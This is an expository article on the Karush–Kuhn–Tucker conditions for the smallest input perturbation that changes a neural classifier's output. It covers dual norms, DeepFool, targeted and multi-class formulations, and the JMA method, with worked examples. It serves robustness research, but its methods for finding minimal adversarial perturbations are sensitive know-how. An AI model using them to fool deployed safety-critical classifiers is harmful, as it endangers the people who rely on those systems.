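# Optimality conditions for the smallest input perturbation that changes a classifier's output

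## What is the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's output?

A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and assigns it one of a fixed set of classes. Adding a small vector δ, called a perturbation, to the input may change the class. The size of the smallest perturbation that does so (several may tie) is the distance from the original input to the nearest input with a different class. Finding such a perturbation is a constrained optimisation problem in which we minimise the size of δ subject to the class changing. Under mild assumptions, solutions of such problems satisfy a standard set of equations and inequalities called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions.

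For neural networks, the distance can be surprisingly short. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, each an image of 784 pixels with intensities between 0 and 1. They found perturbations that made the network misclassify every training image, with an average root-mean-square change of 0.065 per pixel. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors in the same network, and noise with standard deviation 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of the images. Small perturbations that change the output therefore exist, but random noise rarely produces them, so finding them takes optimisation.

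### Scores, the logit gap and the decision boundary

A neural network classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines logits as the inputs to the softmax function, which turns them into non-negative numbers that add up to one and can be treated as probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the logits are enough to determine which class the classifier chooses.

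Write z_j(x) for the logit of class j at input x, and c for the correct class. The logit gap is

f(x) = z_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of z_j(x).

If a network gives an image of a cat the logits 5.0 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and 1.1 for "fox", the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class is 1.8. In general, the gap between the correct class c and another class j is f_j(x) = z_c(x) − z_j(x), where z_j(x) is the logit for class j, and f(x) is the smallest of these gaps. f(x) is positive when the classifier is right and negative when another class has the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs with f(x) = 0, where the correct class ties with the highest-scoring other class.

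### Norms and dual norms

The smallest perturbation depends on how size is measured, usually with one of three norms. The ℓ1 norm of a perturbation δ is the sum of the absolute changes |δ_i|, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. Changing one greyscale pixel from 0 to 1 has size 1 in all three norms. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.1 has size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1.

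The smallest perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) describes minimal ℓ∞ perturbations as making small changes to every feature, minimal ℓ1 perturbations as changing few features and sometimes just one, and minimal ℓ2 perturbations as falling in between. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly, and they leave open which is best.

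Each norm on perturbations comes with a dual norm, which measures gradients. For a vector w, the dual norm ‖w‖_* is the largest value that the inner product w·v can take when ‖v‖ ≤ 1. If w is the gradient of the gap, this is the fastest rate at which the gap can fall per unit of perturbation. An ℓp norm pairs with the ℓq norm for which 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ2 pairs with itself, ℓ∞ with ℓ1, and ℓ1 with ℓ∞. The definition gives at once the inequality

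|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_* ‖δ‖,

known as Hölder's inequality for these pairs.

A linear classifier shows how the pairing works. Take two pixels and a gap f(x₀ + δ) = 1.4 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, so that the gradient is w = (3, 4) everywhere. To bring the gap to zero, w·δ has to equal −1.4, and by the inequality no δ shorter than 1.4/‖w‖_* can manage that. For each norm some perturbation of exactly that length does:

| Norm of δ | Dual norm of w = (3, 4) | Shortest distance | Perturbation that attains it |
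|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ norm: 4 | 0.35 | (0, −0.35) |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 norm: 5 | 0.28 | (−0.168, −0.224) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 norm: 7 | 0.20 | (−0.2, −0.2) |

The ℓ1 solution changes only the pixel with the steeper slope. The ℓ∞ solution changes both pixels by the maximum amount allowed, and the ℓ2 solution follows the gradient. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states as a lemma that the ℓ2 distance from a point to a linear boundary is the absolute value of the linear function at that point divided by the length of its weight vector. With several classes, Hein and Andriushchenko take the minimum of the same quotient over all rival classes. Deep networks have no such formula, because their gradients change from point to point.

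### Two ways to pose the problem

For an input x₀ and a chosen norm, the minimum-norm problem is

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x₀ + δ) ≤ 0.

The solution is δ*, the nearest boundary point is x* = x₀ + δ*, and the distance to the boundary is R = ‖δ*‖. A tie counts as a change. With a strict inequality, there would usually be no smallest perturbation, since perturbations could keep getting shorter as they approached the boundary. If the classifier is already wrong at x₀, then δ = 0 satisfies the constraint and R = 0.

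The fixed-budget problem exchanges the objective and the constraint:

minimise f(x₀ + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The fixed-budget problem is to find v(ε), the lowest gap that a perturbation within a budget ε can reach. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so v never rises as ε grows, and R is the smallest ε at which v(ε) is zero or less. Solving the problem at one ε therefore shows only whether R exceeds that ε, while knowing R is enough to determine whether the gap can reach zero or less at any budget.

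*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compares the two formulations, calling them the "min-radius form" and the "max-loss form". The max-loss form maximizes a general training loss, and the choice of loss matters. The usual cross-entropy loss equals log(1 + Σ exp(−f_j)), with the sum over the wrong classes. With two classes, this is a decreasing function of the single gap f_j, so maximizing the loss and minimizing the gap have the same solutions. With more classes, the loss can rise because the scores of several wrong classes move slightly closer to the correct class's score, even though none exceeds it.

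Most published comparisons of robust models use one fixed budget ε, and the ranking they produce depends on it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε against ε. Two models' curves can cross, which reverses their ranking. Moving ε away from the standard value shifted 17 models by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, and all ten models by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking on the larger ImageNet benchmark. The whole curve can be computed from the individual inputs' distances, which is a good practical reason to prefer the minimum-norm problem.

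It is also the older of the two for deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues first stated it, minimising the ℓ2 norm subject to the network returning a chosen wrong label and every pixel staying between 0 and 1. They observed that the minimiser need not be unique and that computing it exactly is hard in general, so they approximated it. Security researchers had earlier asked a similar question about spam filters and other detectors. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies how an adversary who can only query a detector can find an undetected input at nearly minimal cost, including costs given by ℓp norms. The detectors it considers split the inputs into two sets, one of them convex, which is a much simpler geometry than a deep network's.

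### Why the distance matters

No perturbation smaller than R can change the classifier's output. This holds whether the perturbation comes from an attacker, a faulty sensor or any other source, and it includes attacks that nobody has invented yet. Hein and Andriushchenko consider such guarantees "absolutely necessary" once a classifier is part of a safety-critical system such as a self-driving car.

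R is rarely known exactly, and researchers mostly work with bounds. Any perturbation that changes the classifier's output is at least as large as R, so a search algorithm that finds one gives an upper bound. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every perturbation up to some size, which Carlini and Wagner describe as sound but substantially harder to carry out. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) derives a lower bound by dividing each gap f_j(x₀) by a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast that gap can change per unit of perturbation, and taking the smallest quotient. A weak search overestimates R and makes the classifier look more robust than it is, while a loose proof underestimates R, which is safer but may give a bound too small to be useful.

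R depends on both the input and the norm. In the two-pixel example, the same boundary is at a distance of 0.2 from the input in ℓ∞ and 0.35 in ℓ1, and both distances are equally correct.

### The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions

Both problems have the general form

minimise J(u) subject to g_i(u) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, k,

with J and the g_i differentiable. A constraint is active at u if g_i(u) = 0. A point u satisfies the KKT conditions if there are numbers λ₁, …, λ_k, called multipliers, such that

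1. ∇J(u) + Σ λ_i ∇g_i(u) = 0 (stationarity);
2. g_i(u) ≤ 0 for every i (feasibility);
3. λ_i ≥ 0 for every i (non-negative multipliers);
4. λ_i g_i(u) = 0 for every i (complementary slackness).

Complementary slackness requires the multiplier of every inactive constraint to be zero, so only the constraints active at u appear in the stationarity equation. The equation then means that moving u in any direction that decreases J would push at least one active constraint above zero.

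Kuhn and Tucker published the theorem in *Nonlinear Programming* in 1951. Cottle (2012) recounts that William Karush had obtained the same result in his 1939 master's thesis at the University of Chicago, which is why his name now comes first. The proof starts from the fact that, at a local minimiser, no small step that respects the active constraints can lower J. To first order, this means ∇J·d ≥ 0 for every direction d with ∇g_i·d ≤ 0 for all active i. Farkas's lemma, a result about linear inequalities, then guarantees that −∇J is a combination of the active constraints' gradients with non-negative coefficients, which are the multipliers.

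This argument assumes that feasible points exist in every direction the gradients permit, which is sometimes false. A constraint qualification is an assumption that rules out the exceptions, and Kuhn and Tucker give an example where the argument fails without one. Their problem is to maximise x₁ subject to x₂ ≤ (1 − x₁)³, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. The feasible region narrows to a cusp at (1, 0), which is the solution. There, the gradients of both active constraints are vertical while the gradient of the objective is horizontal, so no multipliers can balance them. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) requires the gradients of the active constraints to be linearly independent, a common qualification that excludes such points.

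A point can satisfy all four conditions without being the minimiser. An example in one variable is the problem of minimising ½u² subject to 2 + u − u² ≤ 0. The constraint holds when u ≤ −1 or u ≥ 2, and the stationarity condition is u + λ(1 − 2u) = 0. If λ = 0, then u = 0, which violates the constraint. So λ is positive, and by complementary slackness u is either −1 or 2. Stationarity then gives λ = 1/3 for u = −1 and λ = 2/3 for u = 2, so both points satisfy all four conditions. The objective is ½ at u = −1 and 2 at u = 2, so only u = −1 is the minimiser.

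The example is the minimum-norm problem for a one-pixel classifier with a boundary on either side of the input. The point u = 2 satisfies the KKT conditions because they are local. They use only the functions' values and gradients at one point, so a closer boundary elsewhere does not affect them. They are also first-order conditions, so they do not account for curvature. Ye shows that a zero gradient does not guarantee a minimum using the function x³, whose derivative is zero at x = 0 although the function keeps decreasing to the left. In convex problems every KKT point is a global minimiser, so neither limitation matters. The gap of a neural network is generally not convex in its input, so a KKT point is only a candidate for the smallest perturbation.

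The deep-learning literature also uses KKT conditions in which the unknowns are the network's weights θ. These conditions are for minimising ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i Φ(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example x_i with label y_i = ±1, where Φ is the network's output. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky: for a class of networks whose output scales with a power of the weights, an idealised form of gradient descent on the logistic or exponential loss, once that loss is low enough, makes the direction of the weights approach that of a KKT point of this problem. Each training example has its own multiplier. In the minimum-norm perturbation problem, the weights are fixed, the unknown is δ, and the multiplier is for the constraint f ≤ 0, which requires the classifier's answer to change.

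## What do the KKT conditions say about the smallest perturbation?

The KKT conditions are simplest when there are two classes, no limits on the pixel values, and a gap f that is differentiable around the nearest boundary point. The minimum-norm problem then has a single smooth constraint, f(x₀ + δ) ≤ 0. We also assume that the classifier is right at x₀, so f(x₀) > 0 and the smallest perturbation is nonzero.

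### The Euclidean case

Minimising ‖δ‖ and minimising ½‖δ‖² give the same perturbation, and the second objective is easier to differentiate, since its gradient is δ itself. With η as the multiplier of the constraint, the four conditions become

1. δ* + η∇f(x*) = 0;
2. f(x*) ≤ 0;
3. η ≥ 0;
4. η f(x*) = 0.

If η were zero, the first condition would give δ* = 0 and x* = x₀, which violates the second. So η is positive, and the fourth condition then requires f(x*) = 0. In other words, the constraint is active and the smallest perturbation ends exactly on the decision boundary. Rearranging the first condition gives

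δ* = −η∇f(x*),

and taking the length of both sides gives R = η‖∇f(x*)‖, or

η = R / ‖∇f(x*)‖.

We can also show without multipliers that the smallest perturbation ends on the boundary. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) argue this by contradiction in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*. If f were negative at x₀ + δ*, then, because f is continuous and positive at x₀, it would equal zero at x₀ + tδ* for some t between 0 and 1. But tδ* is shorter than δ*, so δ* would not be the smallest perturbation. This argument uses only continuity, so it holds for every norm and for networks whose gap is not differentiable everywhere.

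The formula for η, by contrast, requires a non-zero gradient at x*, which is the constraint qualification for a problem with one constraint. For a single pixel with x₀ = 0 and f(x) = (2 − x)³, the smallest perturbation is δ* = 2. But the derivative of f at 2 is zero, so the stationarity condition becomes 2 + η·0 = 0, which no η satisfies.

The value of η depends on the function f as well as on the boundary. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves the boundary and δ* where they were, but it makes the gradient ten times longer and η ten times smaller. (A later section explains η as a measure of how sensitive the decision is.)

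### A right angle at the boundary

The gap is zero everywhere on the boundary, so its gradient at a boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary. Since δ* is a multiple of that gradient, the smallest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. The minus sign means that δ* points towards lower values of f, from the correct class to the other one. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) state that a minimal ℓ2 perturbation is orthogonal to the boundary and ends on it.

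We can also see geometrically that the smallest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. If a ball around x₀ grows until it first touches the boundary, the radius to the point of contact is the smallest perturbation. The ball and the boundary have the same tangent plane at that point, and a ball's radius is perpendicular to the tangent plane at its end. If the perturbation met the boundary at a slant, we could shorten it by moving its endpoint slightly along the boundary.

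The KKT conditions require the cosine of the angle between −δ* and ∇f(x*) to be 1, and researchers test the output of search algorithms for this. As with any KKT point, passing the test does not prove that the perturbation is the smallest. For example, suppose the correct class occupies the inside of a circle and x₀ lies inside it but not at the centre. The line through x₀ and the centre meets the circle at a right angle at both the nearest boundary point and the farthest, so the perturbations to both points pass.

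### The linear classifier

If f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere, and the conditions have an explicit solution. Stationarity gives δ* = −ηw. Substituting this into f(x₀ + δ*) = 0 gives f(x₀) − η‖w‖² = 0, so

η = f(x₀)/‖w‖², δ* = −f(x₀)w/‖w‖², R = f(x₀)/‖w‖.

For f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and x₀ = (3, 4), the gap is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so η = 20/25 = 0.8. The smallest perturbation is −0.8 × (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length R = 4. It leads to x* = (0.6, 0.8), where the gap is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. The general formula, R divided by the length of the gradient, also gives η = 4/5 = 0.8. Because the problem is convex, no boundary point is closer to x₀.

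### The gradient belongs to x*, not to x₀

For a nonlinear classifier, δ* = −η∇f(x₀ + δ*) is not a formula for δ*, because the unknown perturbation appears on both sides. An obvious shortcut is to use the gradient at x₀ instead and to treat f as linear, which gives the step

−f(x₀)∇f(x₀)/‖∇f(x₀)‖².

The algorithm introduced in *DeepFool* (2015) repeats this step from each new point until the class changes. Each step solves the linearised problem exactly, as Brau and colleagues point out, but it does not solve the original problem. An elliptical boundary shows the difference.

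Let f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 8 and x₀ = (3, 3), where the gap f(x₀) is 37. The perturbation δ* = (−1, −2) moves x₀ to the boundary point x* = (2, 1). The gradient there is (4, 8), and δ* is −¼ of it, so the KKT conditions hold with η = 0.25. Because the region where f ≤ 0 is convex, x* is the nearest boundary point to x₀, at a distance of √5 (about 2.24).

At x₀, however, the gradient is (6, 24), which points in a noticeably different direction. The linear step has length 1.50, which is too short. It ends at (2.64, 1.55), where the gap is still 8.6 and the class has not changed. Continuing in the same direction reaches the boundary at a distance of 2.35 from x₀, about 5% farther than necessary, because the direction is also wrong.

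Trained image classifiers have curved decision boundaries. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature for 50 CIFAR-10 test images and found that, at every boundary point they examined, the boundary bent towards the input in some directions and away from it in others. Networks trained on deliberately perturbed inputs (adversarial training) had flatter boundaries. A linear gap has a flat boundary, so the linear formula can only approximate the solution for networks with curved boundaries. Paiton and colleagues consider an exact solution infeasible for deep networks.

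The approximation's accuracy depends mainly on how much the gradient changes between x₀ and the boundary. Brau and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a search along the gradient at x₀ for inputs within a certain distance of the boundary, where that distance depends on the first and second derivatives of f. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) includes a simpler estimate in a proof. If g is the length of the gradient at x₀, a step of length 2f(x₀)/g against that gradient covers twice the linear distance. If the gradient never differs from its value at x₀ by more than g/3 within that radius, f falls at a rate of at least 2g/3 along the step. The class then changes, because f drops by at least 4f(x₀)/3 in total, to −f(x₀)/3 or lower.

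The same assumption bounds R from above and below. The gap falls at a rate of at least 2g/3, so it reaches zero within 1.5 times the linear distance. It cannot fall faster than 4g/3 in any direction, so no perturbation shorter than 0.75 times the linear distance changes the class. The assumption is hard to verify for a large network because it concerns the gradient at every point of a ball.

For some nonlinear functions, a single gradient step gives the exact smallest perturbation. Suppose f(x) is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on the side of the correct class and negative on the other. Where the nearest boundary point is unique, the gradient has length one and points directly away from that point, so it is the same at x₀ as at x*. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that the perturbation −f(x₀)∇f(x₀) then changes the class and that no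 shorter one does, so gradient-based attacks can succeed in one step.

*Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) gives the example f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1, the signed distance to the unit circle. At (3, 4) the gap is 4 and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8), so one step leads to (0.6, 0.8). That is also the nearest point in the linear example, because the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 touches the unit circle there. But ‖x‖ − 1 has no gradient at the origin. A non-affine function can't avoid such exceptions, because the only smooth functions whose gradient has length one throughout the input space are affine (linear plus a constant). The networks proposed in the paper have gradients of length one almost everywhere and only approximate a signed distance. The logit gap of an ordinary network is not a distance, so one step from x₀ is generally exact only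 in the linear case.

### Other norms

In a general norm the objective is ‖δ‖ itself, with μ as the multiplier of the constraint. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms have kinks, for example where one pixel's change passes through zero or where two pixels tie for the largest change. At a kink there is no gradient, and the subdifferential takes its place. A vector v belongs to the subdifferential ∂‖δ‖ if

‖u‖ ≥ ‖δ‖ + v·(u − δ) for every vector u.

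The right-hand side is a linear function of u that touches the norm at δ and never rises above it. Where the norm is differentiable, its gradient is the only such v. Stationarity now reads

−μ∇f(x*) ∈ ∂‖δ*‖.

The subdifferential has a simple description when δ is not zero. Setting u = 0 in the inequality gives v·δ ≥ ‖δ‖, and setting u = 2δ gives v·δ ≤ ‖δ‖, so v·δ = ‖δ‖. The inequality then reduces to v·u ≤ ‖u‖ for every u, which means that the dual norm of v is at most 1. Since u = δ attains equality, the dual norm is exactly 1. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, use this description for the ℓp norms. Putting −μ∇f(x*) in place of v gives two results:

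μ = 1/‖∇f(x*)‖_*,

−∇f(x*)·δ* = ‖∇f(x*)‖_* R.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) attach the multiplier to the norm instead of the constraint in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. Their multiplier therefore equals the dual norm of the gradient, which is 1/μ, where μ is the multiplier on the constraint.

The second result is the case of equality in Hölder's inequality, and it generalises the right angle. No perturbation of size R lowers the linear approximation of f at x* more than δ* does. If some vector v of size R did, moving δ* slightly towards v would keep its size at or below R and push the gap below zero. We could then shrink the new perturbation and still change the class, so δ* would not be a local minimiser.

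With the ℓ2 norm, equality holds only if δ* and −∇f(x*) point in the same direction, which is the right-angle condition again. The two multipliers satisfy η = Rμ, because at δ* the gradient of ½‖δ‖² is R times the gradient of ‖δ‖. In the linear example, μ = 1/5 = 0.2 and η = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

For any ℓp norm with p strictly between 1 and ∞, equality determines the perturbation coordinate by coordinate. Writing g_i for the i-th component of ∇f(x*) and q for the exponent of the dual norm, it gives

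δ*_i = −R sign(g_i) (|g_i| / ‖∇f(x*)‖_q)^(q−1).

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives the corresponding formula for the best perturbation of a linear function. The size of each pixel's change is proportional to the magnitude of its gradient raised to the power q − 1, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ2, the exponent is 1, so each change is proportional to the gradient. As p grows, the exponent approaches zero and the changes become equal in size. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and nearly all of the change falls on the pixels with the largest gradient magnitudes.

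For a linear classifier w·δ* = −f(x₀), so the equality gives the same quotient as in the earlier two-pixel example:

R = f(x₀)/‖w‖_*.

The fixed-budget problem gives the same answer. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) shows that the worst perturbation within a budget ε lowers a linear score by ε‖w‖_*, where ‖w‖_* is the dual norm of the weights. The lowest gap is therefore v(ε) = f(x₀) − ε‖w‖_*, which reaches zero at ε = R = f(x₀)/‖w‖_*. *Enhancing Robustness of Neural Networks through Fourier Stabilization* (2021) averages this quotient over all binary inputs to measure the robustness of individual neurons.

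Godfrey and colleagues extend the formula to an attacker who can change only some coordinates. The numerator stays the same, and the denominator becomes the dual norm of the weights on those coordinates alone. If the attacker can change d randomly chosen coordinates out of n, the denominator is multiplied by roughly (d/n)^(1/q), provided p > 1. Restricting the attacker to a quarter of the pixels should therefore double the ℓ2 distance and quadruple the ℓ∞ distance.

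They tested this scaling on deep networks, including a ResNet50 classifying 10,000 ImageNet images, using a standard gradient-based attack on the fixed-budget problem. They plotted the attack's success rate against ε for each number of accessible coordinates. Multiplying ε by (d/n)^(1/q) made the curves almost coincide in both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm. This is good evidence that distances in deep networks scale with dimension much as they do in a linear model. The evidence is weaker for any single image, because the curves are averages and the attack may not find the smallest perturbation.

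### ℓ∞: every pixel that matters changes by the full amount

The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, so the equality becomes

−Σ g_i δ*_i = R Σ |g_i|.

No change |δ*_i| exceeds R, so no term on the left exceeds the corresponding term on the right. The sums can be equal only if every pair of terms is equal, which means δ*_i = −R sign(g_i) wherever g_i is not zero. Let J be the set of coordinates whose change has the maximum size R. Then

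- for every j in J, g_j and δ*_j have opposite signs, or g_j is zero;
- for every k outside J, g_k is zero.

This is the optimality condition of Xu and colleagues. They state the first part as opposite signs, but their proof, like this one, also allows a zero gradient. This happens, for example, when the gap does not depend on some pixel. That pixel can then change by any amount up to and including R without affecting the gap or the size of the perturbation.

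Their own proof does not use dual norms, and it shows more directly where the condition comes from. Starting at δ*, shrinking the change in every coordinate of J by a tiny amount lowers the ℓ∞ norm, as long as the other coordinates move only slightly. Because δ* is a local minimiser, f must be positive at every perturbation reached in this way. If one coordinate k outside J moves by a small amount s, and the changes in J shrink by only s², then f changes by s g_k to first order. It has to rise whether s is positive or negative, which is possible only if g_k = 0. For a coordinate j in J, we can shrink its change by s and the others in J by s². Moving pixel j back towards its original value must not lower f to first order, so g_j cannot have the same sign as δ*_j.

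Informally, the second part holds because a pixel whose change is below the maximum can change a little more without increasing the ℓ∞ norm. If the gap depended on that pixel to first order, we could change it to lower the gap and then shrink all the largest changes together, so the original perturbation would not be the smallest.

In the linear example the weights are 3 and 4, both nonzero, so both pixels have to change by the same amount. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 7, so R = 20/7 (about 2.86), the perturbation is (−20/7, −20/7), and μ = 1/7. Because the two changes tie for the maximum, the norm being minimized has no ordinary gradient at the solution.

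A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and the condition requires each of them either to change by exactly R in the right direction or to have no first-order effect on the gap at x*. If the gradient is non-zero in every coordinate, all 3,072 changes have the same size and differ only in sign.

Xu and colleagues checked a relaxed version of the KKT conditions on boundary points computed with FAB, an algorithm that repeatedly projects onto a linear approximation of the boundary. They required the gap to be within 0.1 of zero, more than 90% of the coordinates in J to satisfy the sign condition, and more than 80% of the remaining coordinates to have a gradient smaller than 0.1 in absolute value. With 100 iterations, about 85% of the correctly classified inputs passed. With 20 iterations, the points passed the first two checks but barely met the third.

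The third check also depends on a convention. Dividing all the logits by ten would leave every classification unchanged but make the fixed cut-off of 0.1 ten times looser. A cut-off relative to the size of the whole gradient would avoid this.

### ℓ1: only the steepest pixels change

The dual of the ℓ1 norm is the ℓ∞ norm. With G for the largest |g_i|, the equality reads

−Σ g_i δ*_i = G Σ |δ*_i|.

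Again each term on the left is at most the corresponding term on the right, so every pair must be equal. A coordinate can therefore change only if |g_i| = G, and its change must oppose the sign of g_i. ℓ1 solutions are sparse because a unit of change in any pixel adds the same amount to the norm, so changing a pixel with a smaller effect on the gap would make the perturbation larger than necessary.

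In the linear example the second pixel has the larger weight, 4, and takes the whole change. The distance is R = 20/4 = 5, the perturbation is (0, −5), and μ = 1/4. If both weights were 4, the two pixels could share the change in any proportion and the distance would stay the same. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* notes that for any linear function, when several coordinates tie for the largest gradient, any way of dividing the budget among them is optimal, provided each change has the correct sign.

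Exact ties between gradient components would be a coincidence in a linear classifier with arbitrary weights, but in a nonlinear one the minimisation itself can produce them. For the ellipse f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 8 with x₀ = (3, 3), the gradient at x₀ is (6, 24), so reducing the second pixel is at first four times as effective as reducing the first. This advantage shrinks as the second pixel decreases, and at x₂ = 0.75 both slopes equal 6, while f is still 3.25. Reaching the boundary with the smallest ℓ1 norm therefore requires reducing both pixels. The ℓ1 minimiser is about (2.53, 0.63), where both components of the gradient are 5.06. The perturbation is (−0.47, −2.37), with an ℓ1 norm of 2.84. The number of pixels that an ℓ1 solution changes thus depends on how many gradient components tie for the largest magnitude at x*, which cannot be determined from the gradient at x₀.

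## How do several classes, pixel limits and ReLU units change the conditions?

The conditions so far assume two classes, no limits on the pixel values and a differentiable gap. Most image classifiers meet none of these assumptions. Additional classes and pixel limits add constraints, each with its own multiplier. ReLU units put kinks in the gap, and the gap has no gradient at these kinks.

### Changing the answer to a chosen class

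A targeted change makes the classifier output one particular class t. It is not enough for t to score as high as the correct class, because a third class may score higher than both. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, therefore require t to score at least as high as every other class:

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to z_i(x₀ + δ) − z_t(x₀ + δ) ≤ 0 for every i ≠ t.

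With K classes there are K − 1 constraints. If λ_i is the multiplier for class i, stationarity gives

δ* = Σ λ_i (∇z_t(x*) − ∇z_i(x*)), with every λ_i ≥ 0.

Each vector in the sum points in the direction that most quickly increases the score of t relative to that of one other class. By complementary slackness, λ_i is zero for every class that scores below t at x*, so only the classes that tie with t contribute.

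For example, take x₀ = (0, 0) and the logits 0 for "cat", x₁ − x₂ − 1 for "dog" and x₁ − 2 for "fox". The classifier outputs "cat" at x₀, and the target is "fox". Raising x₁ to 2 makes the logits of "fox" and "cat" equal, but at (2, 0) the logit of "dog" is 1, so the classifier outputs "dog". The logit of "fox" is at least that of "dog" only if x₂ ≥ 1. The nearest point with x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≥ 1 is (2, 1), where all three logits are zero, at a distance of √5 (about 2.24).

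The gradients of the two constraints are (−1, 0) for "cat" and (0, −1) for "dog". The multipliers are 2 and 1, since 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1). The perturbation is a combination of the perpendiculars to the two boundaries that meet at its endpoint, but it isn't perpendicular to either boundary.

### Computing several multipliers at once

Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *JMA*, turn the targeted problem into a small problem about the multipliers. They replace the logits by their linear approximation at x₀. Let M be the matrix whose rows are ∇z_i(x₀) − ∇z_t(x₀), one for each class i ≠ t, and let b be the vector of the differences z_t(x₀) − z_i(x₀). The constraints become Mδ ≤ b, and stationarity gives δ* = −Mᵀλ*. Putting this back into the problem leaves

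minimise ½‖Mᵀλ‖² + b·λ subject to λ ≥ 0.

This is a non-negative least squares problem, which fast solvers can handle. For a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier it has nine unknowns, while the original problem has 3,072. In the cat, dog and fox example, the function to minimise is ½(λ₁² + λ₂²) − 2λ₁ − λ₂, where λ₁ belongs to "cat" and λ₂ to "dog". Its minimum is at λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, as before.

Tondi and colleagues derive the formula differently. They first compute the smallest perturbation that produces a given change in the network's output scores, and then look for the score change that reaches the target class with the smallest perturbation. The second step is necessary because some scores need a larger perturbation to change than others, so the point in the target's region with the closest scores may require a larger change to the pixels than a point farther away.

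The result is exact only for the linear approximation. If the full step does not reach the target class, JMA takes a small step in the same direction and recomputes the gradients. Once it reaches the target class, it shortens the last step by binary search. The multipliers therefore satisfy the KKT conditions of the linearised problem, which uses the gradients at the current point instead of those at x*.

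The extra multipliers may not help much with ordinary classifiers, since Tondi and colleagues accept that changing one or two logits at a time is already close to optimal for them. They matter more when a network assigns several labels to one image. A network that reports which of 20 kinds of object appear in a photograph has 2²⁰ possible answers, about a million. One constraint per competing answer would be impractical, but each label has its own threshold, so 20 constraints are enough. With this version of the method, Tondi and colleagues could change up to 10 of the 20 labels at once as intended.

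### Changing the answer to any other class

An untargeted change requires only one rival class to score at least as high as the correct class. The gap f is the smallest of the gaps f_j, so f ≤ 0 when any f_j ≤ 0. The set of perturbations that change the answer is therefore the union of the sets for each rival. If R_j is the shortest distance at which f_j reaches zero, then R is the smallest of the R_j.

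In the example, R_fox = 2 and R_dog = 1/√2 (about 0.71), so R = 1/√2. The targeted distance to "fox" was longer than R_fox, at 2.24, because "dog" also had to score no higher than "fox". Such constraints don't change the distance to the nearest rival. At the nearest boundary point, f is zero, so no class scores higher than the correct one, and a rival that ties with it scores at least as high as every class. The smallest targeted distance is therefore also R.

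A simple way to solve the untargeted problem is therefore to solve one problem per rival class and keep the smallest perturbation. Beuzeville and colleagues recommend this method, citing Carlini and Wagner's argument that it is often more accurate than one search over all rivals together. However, ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the method requires solving 999 problems for every image.

Now suppose that two rivals tie with the correct class at an untargeted minimiser, so that f₁(x*) = f₂(x*) = 0. Every perturbation with f₁ ≤ 0 changes the answer, so none of them is shorter than δ*. This makes δ* the smallest perturbation for the first rival alone, and by the same argument for the second rival alone. If neither gradient is zero, stationarity must hold for each rival separately:

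δ* = −η₁∇f₁(x*) = −η₂∇f₂(x*).

The two gradients must therefore point in the same direction, so the two boundaries touch at the minimiser x* without crossing.

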